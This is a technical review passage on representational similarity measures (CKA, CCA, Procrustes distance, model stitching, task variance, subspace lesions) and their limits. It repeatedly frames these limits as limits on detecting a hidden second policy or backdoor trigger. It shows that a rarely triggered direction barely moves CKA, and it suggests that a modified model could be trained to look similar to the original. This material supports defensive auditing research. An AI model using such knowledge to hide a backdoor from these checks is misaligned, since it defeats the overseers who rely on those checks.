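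Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, where trained networks computed properties of permutations, which are orderings of a list of numbers. Two of these properties were the number of descents, or places where a number is followed by a smaller one, and the number of recoils, which equals the number of descents in the inverse permutation. CKA between the descent network and the recoil network was higher when the second network received the inverse of each permutation than when both received the same one. Applying the corresponding transformation raised CKA for all eight pairs of related properties, so the score depends on how the two networks' inputs are paired.

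A single similarity table measures task overlap more directly than a comparison of two tables does. If only the output weights learn, the gradient of the output for an input is the layer's activity on that input. The table's entry K_ij, before centering, is then the neural tangent kernel for inputs i and j. The entries that link task A's inputs to task B's inputs show how much learning carries over between the tasks. CKA compares the whole table with a second one, so it does not report these entries.

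There are at least four ways to set up a suitable pair, and they answer different questions.

| Representations to compare | Question |
|---|---|
| One network before and after it learns task B, on the same inputs | How much did learning B change the layer's responses to these inputs? |
| One network on the same material under two task instructions | Does the layer arrange the material in the same way for both tasks? |
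| One network on the same inputs with and without a trigger | Does the trigger rearrange the layer's responses? |
| Two networks trained on one task each, on the same inputs | Do the tasks lead to similar features when learned separately? |

Ramasesh and colleagues used the before-and-after comparison to locate forgetting in the later layers of image classifiers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in later layers when it compared four language models with their fine-tuned versions. The inputs used for the comparison don't have to come from either task. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured similarity on random Wikipedia paragraphs with a variant of CKA that uses only each input's nearest neighbors. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised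 fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, even though the models did about equally well on the new task. Like the Fisher measures based on the change in weights, the before-and-after comparison needs a copy of the network saved before it learned the second task.

Comparing a model's activity under two instructions requires only the trained model. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) gave a model the same video with different instructions and compared its activity at all 29 layers. The representations grouped by the task the instruction called for. A high similarity score is hard to interpret in this setup because both prompts contain the same video, so the activity of a layer that encodes only the video will be similar under any instruction.

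Comparing activity with and without a trigger has the same difficulty, since most of the input is identical. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) subtracts a layer's activity on each clean input from its activity on the same input with the trigger, then averages the differences over a dataset. This average includes any change that is the same for every input, which CKA does not detect because centering removes it.

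Comparing separately trained networks is the most common way to study how tasks relate. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, ran 20 networks, each trained on a different visual task, on the same 500 images. They compared the networks' tables of similarities between images and used the results to choose a starting network for a new task. Meng and colleagues compared their single-task networks on 4,096 permutations. The average CKA was 0.14 for pairs of mathematically related properties and 0.09 for other pairs. The difference was statistically significant but small. No two tasks shared a network in these studies. *Layer by Layer* (2024) comes closer to measuring tasks that share a network, by comparing a model trained on many tasks with control models trained on one task each. To reconstruct a planted trigger, *Lie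 Detector* (2025) gives two models the same inputs and searches for a change to those inputs that makes the models' representations as dissimilar as possible.

These comparisons do not measure shared weights. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and found that CKA could match each layer to its counterpart in another network, even though the networks had no weights in common. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that a high score also does not identify what two representations share, because the score condenses the whole arrangement of the inputs into one number.

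### Why high-variance directions dominate CKA

In the four-input example, suppose we replace the second unit of X with one whose activity is 1, −1, −1, 1. The new unit is uncorrelated with both units of Y, so the two representations now share one feature instead of two. The average canonical correlation falls from 1 to ½, but CKA falls only from 0.714 to 0.707.

The reason becomes clear when both scores are written in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions of activity in a layer, ordered by variance. Let λ_i and μ_j be the variances of the components of X and Y, let c_ij be the correlation between component i of X and component j of Y, and let p be the number of components in the smaller representation. Kornblith and colleagues show that

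mean squared CCA = Σ c_ij² / p

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j c_ij² / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ μ_j²).

CCA counts every component equally, whereas CKA weights each match between two components by the variances of both. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive that when random noise of equal variance replaces component k of a representation, CKA between the original and altered versions is about 1 − λ_k²/Σλ_i², where λ_i is the variance of component i. Normalized Bures similarity, which is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, is about 1 − λ_k/Σλ_i. If a layer has two components with variances of 100 and 1, replacing the weaker one lowers CKA by about 0.0001, Bures similarity by about 0.01 and mean squared CCA by about 0.5.

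Networks can rely heavily on directions with low variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to report two features of its input, one that a linear rule can compute and one that requires a highly nonlinear rule. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step treated them the same way. Yet in the layer before that step, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. If each feature occupied a single component, replacing the hard one with noise would lower CKA by no more than about 0.01.

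Lampinen and colleagues also compared this network with others that had learned only one of the features. They used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares tables of similarities between inputs. The two-feature network looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. The hard task therefore barely affected the score, although the network performed it perfectly. A feature's variance is also a poor guide to the resources it uses, since the hard feature presumably took more computation than the easy one.

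Features that appeared less often in the training data also had less variance. The choice of reference inputs can further reduce a rare behavior's share of the variance. Suppose an ordinary model has one main direction with variance 1, and a second model has the same direction plus another that activates with strength 3 only when a trigger is present. If a fraction q of the reference inputs contains the trigger, the extra direction has variance 9q(1 − q), and CKA between the two models is 1/√(1 + 81q²(1 − q)²).

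| Reference inputs with the trigger | Variance of the extra direction | CKA between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.996 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.99996 |

When the trigger is rare, making it ten times rarer shrinks the effect on CKA about a hundredfold. A real layer has many main directions, which would shrink the effect further. A CKA close to 1 on ordinary inputs is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks a second policy. CCA would give 1 in every row of this example, because it compares only as many directions as the smaller representation has, and the main direction is identical in both models.

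Some language models have an even stronger imbalance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2. CKA in such a layer mostly compares those few components. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) therefore removes the five units with the highest variance before it computes CKA between clean and altered inputs. This helps with extreme outliers, but the strongest remaining directions then dominate the score. CCA gives every direction equal weight, so weak signals and noise both count as much as strong signals.

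## Whether these similarity scores track what a network does

CKA gives little weight to weak directions of activity, while CCA gives them as much weight as strong ones. Which is better depends on how much the weak directions matter to what the network does. Ding and colleagues therefore propose two requirements for a score. It should be sensitive, meaning it changes when a change to the representation alters the network's function, and specific, meaning it stays about the same when the change does not.

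CKA can fail both requirements in networks small enough to work out by hand. When the three-weight network learns the conflicting task B, CKA stays at 1 although the loss on A rises. In the example with four inputs, making one unit ten times as active and dividing its weight in the next layer by ten lowers CKA but leaves the output unchanged. These examples don't show how often such failures occur in networks that people actually train.

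### Deleted components and random seeds in BERT

Ding and colleagues ran their first tests on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. To test sensitivity, they deleted increasing numbers of the principal components of a layer's activity, weakest first, and trained a probe on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. With nothing deleted, the probe on the last layer was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

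A similarity score needs a threshold for what counts as a real difference. The researchers set this threshold at the score between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. A deletion counted as detectable once it changed the representation by more than a new set of starting weights would.

| Score | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
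|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA showed a detectable change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) did best on sensitivity but failed the specificity test. It gave the seventh layers of two BERT copies with different seeds a lower similarity than layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy. CKA gave the two seventh layers a higher similarity than layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of the same copy, and Procrustes distance did the same for layers four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to the weak components, which CCA may weight too heavily.

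### Rank correlation with differences in function

Different seeds do produce some real differences in behavior, so a score that changes with the seed isn't always wrong. To allow for this, Ding and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail tests with a graded one. They collected representations that differed in seed, depth or number of deleted components, and used the one that performed best on some test as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded its distance from the reference and the gap in performance. Spearman's rank correlation between the distances and the gaps is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger gap, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

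| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
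| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer of an image classifier | Probe, 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer of an image classifier | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The researchers could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers because the classifiers' layers had more units than there were inputs. Procrustes distance always performed close to the best similarity score, so they recommended it as a starting point for developing better scores.

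The scores predicted what a probe could read much better than they predicted the model's own accuracy. One reason may be that a network doesn't use everything a probe can read. But the tests of the model's accuracy also used inputs unlike those the researchers had used to compute the scores, so the table can't show which difference made prediction harder.

The test with misleading sentence pairs is the most relevant to a hidden second policy. It used 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed about equally on ordinary pairs, but on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Each copy was compared with the one that did best on the misleading pairs, and their similarity on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. The method still needed the misleading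 pairs to choose the copy used for comparison.

Every score failed or nearly failed on the antonym, number and corrupted-image tests, which supplied 28,200 of the study's 30,480 examples. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' accuracies varied less on these tests than on the misleading pairs, or because it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together. A hidden policy could produce no variation on ordinary inputs, which would make it harder to detect than any of these differences.

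### Moving CKA without changing behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that alter CKA and leave behavior alone. The simplest is to take a layer's activity on a set of inputs, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are and shift all the others by the same amount in one direction. As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the altered activity approaches

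ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D,

where x is the centered activity on one input and m is its mean over the inputs that stayed in place. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which estimates how many dimensions the activity effectively occupies from the variances λ_i of its principal components.

The shift creates one direction with enormous variance, which dominates the table of similarities between inputs. Moving a single input can be enough to cause this. If one typical input out of 10,000 moves very far and D is 25, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 have not moved. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

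Davari and colleagues moved an image classifier's activity for some of the images in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activity quickly fell toward 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

They then retrained the same network to preserve its outputs while bringing the CKA between each pair of layers to a chosen value. Making all layers as similar as possible reduced accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them as dissimilar as possible reduced it to 85.4%. They also made the table of scores resemble a picture of a sword or a Christmas tree, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Although they had not specified how the network should reach the chosen values, in the version with all layers made similar, a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, as in the theorem.

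A high score can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network trained on random labels, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful. One likely reason is that images with similar pixels remain similar after almost any first layer, so part of the score comes from the images rather than from anything the networks learned.

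Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA, and they note that many applications may never involve such changes. They advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was produced. Someone checking a model for a hidden policy is in that situation, and a developer could probably train a modified model to score as similar to the original.

### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation. It connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of a second through a linear map with added constants, and trains only that map. If the joined network performs nearly as well as the second network did, the map has converted the first network's activity into a form the second can use.

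The result depends on the method used to train the map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares two methods. Task loss matching trains the map to produce correct labels at the output. Direct matching trains it to bring the mapped activity as close as possible to the second network's own activity on the same input.

Task loss matching failed a basic check. When the researchers compared layers within one network, each layer should have been most similar to itself. CKA, PWCCA, Procrustes distance and direct matching passed in every case, but task loss matching passed for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and 24% in a small vision transformer. Its maps often produced activity that led to the right label but that the receiving network would never produce on its own. Detectors trained on each layer's normal activity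 could often distinguish the mapped activity from it perfectly. Good performance after task loss matching is therefore only weak evidence that two layers are similar, though poor performance is still evidence against it.

The researchers also paired networks trained from different seeds and checked whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other network. With CKA, it was 96% of the time in the convolutional networks but only 35% in the transformers. With PWCCA, the rates were 12.5% and 8.3%, the same as guessing among 8 and 12 layers. With direct matching, scored by the distance left after mapping, the rates were 92.5% and 25%.

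Balogh and Jelasity then repeated the graded tests of Ding and colleagues with both types of network on three image collections. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations with probe accuracy across the six combinations of network type and image collection.

| Score | Deleting components | Varying seed and layer |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
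| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

CKA again did worst on deleted components in some settings, and PWCCA did poorly across seeds. But Procrustes distance lost its advantage and showed no significant correlation in one of the six combinations. Direct matching was the most consistent, but the comparison probably favors it, since both the stitched network and the probe measure how accurately one can classify images from a layer.

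CKA and stitching can give conflicting results. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a joined network can perform well even when CKA drops considerably. The opposite is also possible, because rotating the mapped activity leaves CKA unchanged but would usually ruin the input to the next layer.

Stitching can also rate two networks as similar when they reach the same answer for different reasons. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on images in which the color of an added pixel indicated the class. On images without the pixel, the network did barely better than guessing. They then joined its early layers to the late layers of an ordinary classifier, using images that contained both the object and the pixel. Agreement with the ordinary classifier was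 high in the deep layers under every training method they tried, because the map could convert the first network's activity for the "cat" pixel into the second network's activity for a cat.

To expose the difference, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the first network's activity was almost the same as on a real image. If both networks relied on the same features, the artificial image would produce activity similar to the real one's in both. The researchers trained the map on these artificial images, with the ordinary classifier's response to them as the target, and tested the joined network on real images. Agreement quickly fell to chance for the network that relied on the pixel, but fell much less for a second copy of the ordinary classifier.

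Athanasiadis and colleagues worked only with image classifiers and note that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks' functions are. The pixel experiment still shows a risk for work on hidden policies. Two policies may give the same answers on all the reference inputs for different reasons, and a similarity measure based only on those inputs could rate them as the same.

### Bias with few inputs and many units

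Two unrelated layers of p units, compared on n inputs, get an inflated score of about p/(n + p). The inflation comes from the diagonal of each similarity table, which contains every input's similarity to itself. These entries are positive in both tables whatever the layers compute, so they always match.

If the activity is random with variance 1, each diagonal entry is about p, and the square of each other entry averages p. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, the diagonals contribute np² and the rest averages out to nothing. The sum of squares of either table is about np² + n²p. CKA is therefore about

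np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p),

which approaches 1 when units greatly outnumber inputs.

Units in real layers are correlated, so the chance level of CKA depends more on the effective number of dimensions than on the number of units. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that randomly shuffling how inputs are paired between two representations gives an average CKA of √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1). Here n is the number of inputs, and D_X and D_Y are the representations' participation ratios on those inputs, which measure their effective number of dimensions. If both ratios are 100, the chance level is 0.5 with 201 inputs and 0.01 with 10,001.

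Debiased CKA, the corrected version, leaves out the diagonal entries and adjusts the centering to match. After random shuffling, its average is exactly 0. By the same paper's formula, its typical deviation from 0 for n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare two image networks with brain recordings from people who had seen the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. With brain scans (fMRI), ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one, and with magnetic recordings (MEG) the two were equal. Debiased CKA was slightly positive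 for the correctly ordered fMRI scans and zero for the MEG recordings and all shuffled data. Without the control or the debiasing, the researchers could have reported a similarity between the networks and the MEG recordings that wasn't there.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that greater width or depth alone can raise similarity scores. After calibration against shuffled pairings, CKA no longer gave much support to the idea that large models converge on a common representation, but nearest-neighbor overlap still supported it.

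Shi and colleagues traced part of this result to the calibration. The earlier study took the highest score over all pairs of layers and corrected it using the scores that shuffled data reached in the same search. The chance level of ordinary CKA is highest for the layers with the most effective dimensions, and it can grow with model size faster than the score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. Whether large models converge, as measured by CKA, therefore remains an open question. Debiased CKA avoids this calibration problem because its chance level is 0 for every pair of layers.

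### Outliers and nearest neighbors

Some newer scores compare only the order of distances between inputs. Neighbor overlap is the share of each input's k nearest inputs that are the same in both representations. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines a triplet index as the share of input triplets A, B, C in which A is nearer to the same input, B or C, in both representations. This index is about ½ for unrelated representations, regardless of the number of inputs or units.

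Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points in a set of random data and in the activity of a vision transformer. As they moved the points farther, CKA fell almost to 0, as expected from Davari's theorem. Neighbor overlap also fell almost to 0, which is more surprising because the other 98% of the points had not moved. The version they tested measures nearness by dot products, so a point with huge activity becomes the nearest neighbor of many others. The triplet index can't fall below about 0.94 in this test with 1,000 points, because 94% of the triplets contain only points that did not move.

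Even without outliers, the scores respond to different changes. Shi and colleagues prove that neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs enter or leave each input's k nearest neighbors. If a distortion changes all distances but keeps their order, neighbor overlap stays at 1, whereas CKA can fall close to 0. Soares and colleagues constructed two more cases from tight, widely separated clusters of inputs.

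| Change to the representation | CKA | Neighbor overlap | Triplet index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort all distances but keep their order | can fall close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle the inputs within one of two distant clusters | close to 1 | 1 | below 1 |
| Move one of three clusters from near the first to near the second | about 0.25 | 1 | below 1 |

In the last two rows, neighbor overlap is 1 because k equals the number of other inputs in a cluster. The definition of CKA gives 0.25 when the first two clusters are much farther apart than the third was from the first.

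The change in the middle row could matter for a hidden policy. If a model confused or swapped its answers to a few very similar requests and nothing else changed, CKA would hardly change. The triplet index would fall, but only slightly if those requests were a small share of the reference inputs.

Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With k fixed, adding inputs shrinks each neighborhood, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale. The same two models can therefore score high on a small set and low on a large one. Cloos and colleagues say more generally that a good value for one similarity score and dataset may be a poor one for another.

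### Predicting interference between tasks

Nearly all of these tests compare separate networks, or one layer with an altered copy of itself. They measure how well a score reflects differences in accuracy between two representations of the same inputs. Few studies have tested whether CKA or CCA can predict if two tasks in one network will help or harm each other, which is the question for task overlap.

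The closest evidence comes from research on transfer learning and forgetting. In a master's thesis, Yellapragada asked whether CKA could stand in for the similarity of networks' output functions in transfer learning, and found no strict relation between the two. Dwivedi and Roig's method for choosing a starting network compares networks that have each learned only one task. Ramasesh and colleagues found that CKA identified the right part of the network only after the forgetting had happened, and they did not use it to rank pairs of tasks by how much harm the tasks would do.

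None of these studies reports a correlation between CKA or CCA, computed before training on a second task, and the later loss on the first task. *MixSD* reports correlations between forgetting and a Fisher-based measure, but that measure requires the weights from after training. Shan and colleagues came closest to testing representational overlap directly. They found that forgetting tracked the conflict between two tasks' rules rather than the overlap of their inputs. CKA computed before training on the second task would miss that conflict, because a layer's activity at that point doesn't depend on the outputs the new task will require.

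A direct test would take a network trained on one task and train many copies of it, each on a different second task. Before this second round of training, researchers would compute debiased CKA on a fixed set of inputs, stating how they paired the two tasks' inputs and including a shuffled control. They would then check whether the score ranked the second tasks by how much they reduced performance on the first, and whether that ranking held among tasks with the same inputs but different labels.

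## Task variance, clusters of units and lesion tests

CKA and CCA compare whole layers and need activity recorded on matching inputs. Task variance and lesions don't need matching inputs because they are applied to one task at a time. Task variance measures how much a single unit's activity varies across a task's inputs, and a lesion shows whether the task depends on that unit.

### Task variance and its fractional form

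The task variance of a unit is the variance of its activity across the inputs of one task. If the network runs over time, researchers compute the variance at each time step and average the results:

TV_i(A) = average over t of the variance over j of r_i(j, t),

where r_i(j, t) is the activity of unit i at time t on input j. Fractional task variance (FTV) compares two tasks:

FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)).

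A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 if its activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with variances of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B has an FTV of (0.09 − 0.01)/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.8. Variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also give 0.8, so it makes sense to leave out units that hardly respond to either task.

We can again treat the products w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and w₃x₃ in the three-weight network as the activities of three units. Once the network has learned both tasks in the agreeing case, the variances are (1, 1, 0) in task A and (0, 1, 1) in task B. The FTVs are therefore 1, 0 and −1, which correctly mark the first unit as private to task A, the second as shared and the third as private to task B. The conflicting case gives the same three values, so FTV, like Fisher overlap, doesn't show whether the tasks need the shared unit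 to do the same thing.

### One network with 20 tasks

In 2019, neuroscientists used task variance to study a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back to one another at each time step. It had 256 units and learned 20 tasks modeled on laboratory experiments with animals. The inputs were directions on a circle, presented through two channels, and the network usually had to answer with a direction. In the simplest task, "Go", it pointed toward the stimulus, and in "Anti" it pointed the opposite way. In the decision tasks, it chose the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes with a delay between them. One input unit per task indicated which task to perform. The researchers mixed all the tasks together during training.

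They then listed each unit's 20 task variances, divided them by the largest, and grouped units with similar lists, which gave about 15 clusters. To test what the clusters did, they lesioned one cluster at a time by cutting its units' outgoing connections, and measured the change in performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster mattered mainly for the Anti tasks. Two others each served decisions based on one input channel, and another was active in both immediate and delayed decisions. The clusters therefore corresponded to steps that several tasks shared rather than to individual tasks.

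The clearest separation was between two decision tasks in which both channels carried stimuli and the network had to ignore one. Lesioning one group of units ruined the task that used the first channel and spared the other task, while lesioning a second group did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, which neuroscientists regard as the strongest evidence that two functions depend on separate mechanisms. A third group served both tasks, and lesioning it impaired every decision task. The network switched between tasks through its connections, with the input unit for the second task strongly inhibiting the first group and keeping it silent.

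The researchers informally sorted the FTV distributions of task pairs into five types.

| Relation | Distribution of FTV across units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Peaks near 1 and −1 | Anti and a simple decision |
| Inclusive | Strongly skewed, with no units private to one of the tasks | A simple decision and the same decision with a delay |
| Mixed | One broad peak around 0 | A simple decision and one that requires ignoring a channel |
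| Disjoint-equal | Peaks near 1, 0 and −1 | Two decisions that require ignoring opposite channels |
| Disjoint-mixed | Many private units, and a broad range of shared ones | Responding when two stimuli match in category, and when they don't |

These relations also depended on how the network had learned. When networks learned several tasks in sequence, some networks were trained with a method that, like EWC, protects weights important to earlier tasks. Most units in these networks served both decisions about opposite channels, whereas without protection the two decisions again had mostly private units. The protected networks, where these two tasks overlapped more, also showed less forgetting of earlier tasks overall. Networks in which only some of the weights could change showed the same mixing. One explanation is that tasks have to share units when a network has little capacity left for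 new ones.

### Activation functions and the absence of clusters

To find out when clusters form, the same researchers trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and four strengths of a penalty on high activity. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest their method allowed, and depended most on the activation function. Over 80% of the networks that used ReLU or Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. Both functions keep rising as their input grows. The other two functions were tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero. About 80% of the networks with these saturating functions had only two clusters.

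None of the simpler recurrent networks with saturating functions learned all 20 tasks, so the figures for those functions come from the other architecture, which has gates that control how quickly each unit's activity changes. Architecture made little difference among ReLU and Softplus networks, which suggests the choice of architecture doesn't account for the result. The researchers had no explanation for the effect. Being able to silence a unit completely can't be enough to produce clusters, since the version of tanh without negative values can also do this and didn't produce them.

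*Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) reports task-specialized clusters in recurrent networks and also in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when each is trained on ten working-memory tasks together.

A network without clusters could still keep its tasks separate. Suppose two units have activities a + b and a − b, where a varies only in task A and is otherwise zero, and b does the same for task B. The network's answer to A is half the sum of the activities, and its answer to B is half their difference. Both units have an FTV of 0, and switching off either one halves both answers. But removing the sum destroys only task A, and removing the difference destroys only task B. The tasks are completely separate, along directions that each combine both units. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix did not show the same kind of separation between the sum and the difference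 of two weights.

### Finding separate subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 of these tasks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). They recorded the activity h of all 256 units during two tasks, multiplied it by a matrix Q, and divided the result into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B and a remainder. They trained Q together with two linear readouts so that the first block alone was enough to produce the right output for A, and the second alone for B. To lesion a block, they set it to zero at every time step, converted the result back into unit activities with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue from there.

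The kind of matrix Q can be determines when two tasks count as separate. If Q can only reorder the units, each task needs its own units. If Q can be any rotation, each task needs its own directions, at right angles to the other's. In the most permissive version, Q can be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others, so the two tasks' directions need not be at right angles.

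Saha and colleagues measure the result with a double-dissociation index,

DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B)).

S_A is the accuracy lost on task A from lesioning A's own subspace, and C_A is the accuracy lost on A from lesioning B's subspace. S_B and C_B are the same quantities for task B. The index is high only if each lesion harms its own task much more than the other task.

In one experiment, ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the color of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. An invertible linear map separated the two judgments, while reordering or rotating the units gave an index near zero.

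| Lesion | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The lesions lowered accuracy on their own tasks by 36.4 and 31.4 points and on the other tasks by at most 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the index would be only about 0.37 here even if the separation were perfect. Indices from tasks with different chance levels therefore can't be compared directly. Lesioning the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so it also contained something that both of them used.

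For Anti and the simple decision, which need no common computation, the results were:

| How the subspaces were chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of individual units raised the tanh network's figure only to 0.08. The two tasks were therefore partly separate in that network, although its units did not show this separation. So the lack of clusters in the 2019 networks is weak evidence that their tasks shared machinery.

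The method did not separate every pair of tasks. For the inclusive and mixed pairs, the index never rose above about 0.05 in either kind of network, even with the most favorable settings. The simple decision task and its delayed version share their core computation, and no linear map separated them.

### Why lesions on new trials are a useful check

A matrix Q for 256 units has 65,536 entries, enough to fit coincidences in the recorded trials. Even without such coincidences, the network might not need a given block, because the training objective requires only that the block contain enough information for its task, and the same information may also be present elsewhere. Saha and colleagues therefore tested each lesion in the running network on 500 new trials per task. Removing a subspace that merely fitted the old trials, or that duplicated information available elsewhere, should cause little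 selective harm.

Two controls on the motion and color networks support the result. Random maps that stretched activity exactly as much as the learned ones gave an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the true answers. Using new trials doesn't remove all bias, because the researchers saved several versions of Q during training and kept the one with the largest estimated selective effects, which favors a high index.

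They also applied the method to pretrained image and language models, but evaluated the subspaces by checking which inputs lay close together in them, not by lesioning. In one image model, a linear map yielded separate subspaces for a picture's content and its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbors in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbors in the content subspace did. With reordered units, the ratio was only 1.1. This shows that content and style information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately.

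### Weight masks as a measure of shared parts

Two tasks can use the same units through different weights, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the individual weights that each task needs. They froze a trained network and learned a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask for good performance on one task, with a penalty for every weight it keeps, so the remaining weights should be those the task requires.

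Intersection over union and intersection over minimum both measure how much two tasks' weight masks overlap. Intersection over union divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum divides it by the number in the smaller mask, so it equals 1 when one task's weights are a subset of the other's. The choice of measure matters when tasks need different numbers of weights. In a network that learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every weight that addition did, intersection over union would have been only 1/3.8, or 0.26, while intersection over minimum would have been 1.

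A mask can also serve as a lesion when inverted, because it then removes only the weights that one task needs. Csordás and colleagues did this with networks that learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, each pair with its own input and output units.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for the first pair | 20% | 94% |
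| Feedforward | Those for the second pair | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for the first pair | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for the second pair | 99% | 2% |

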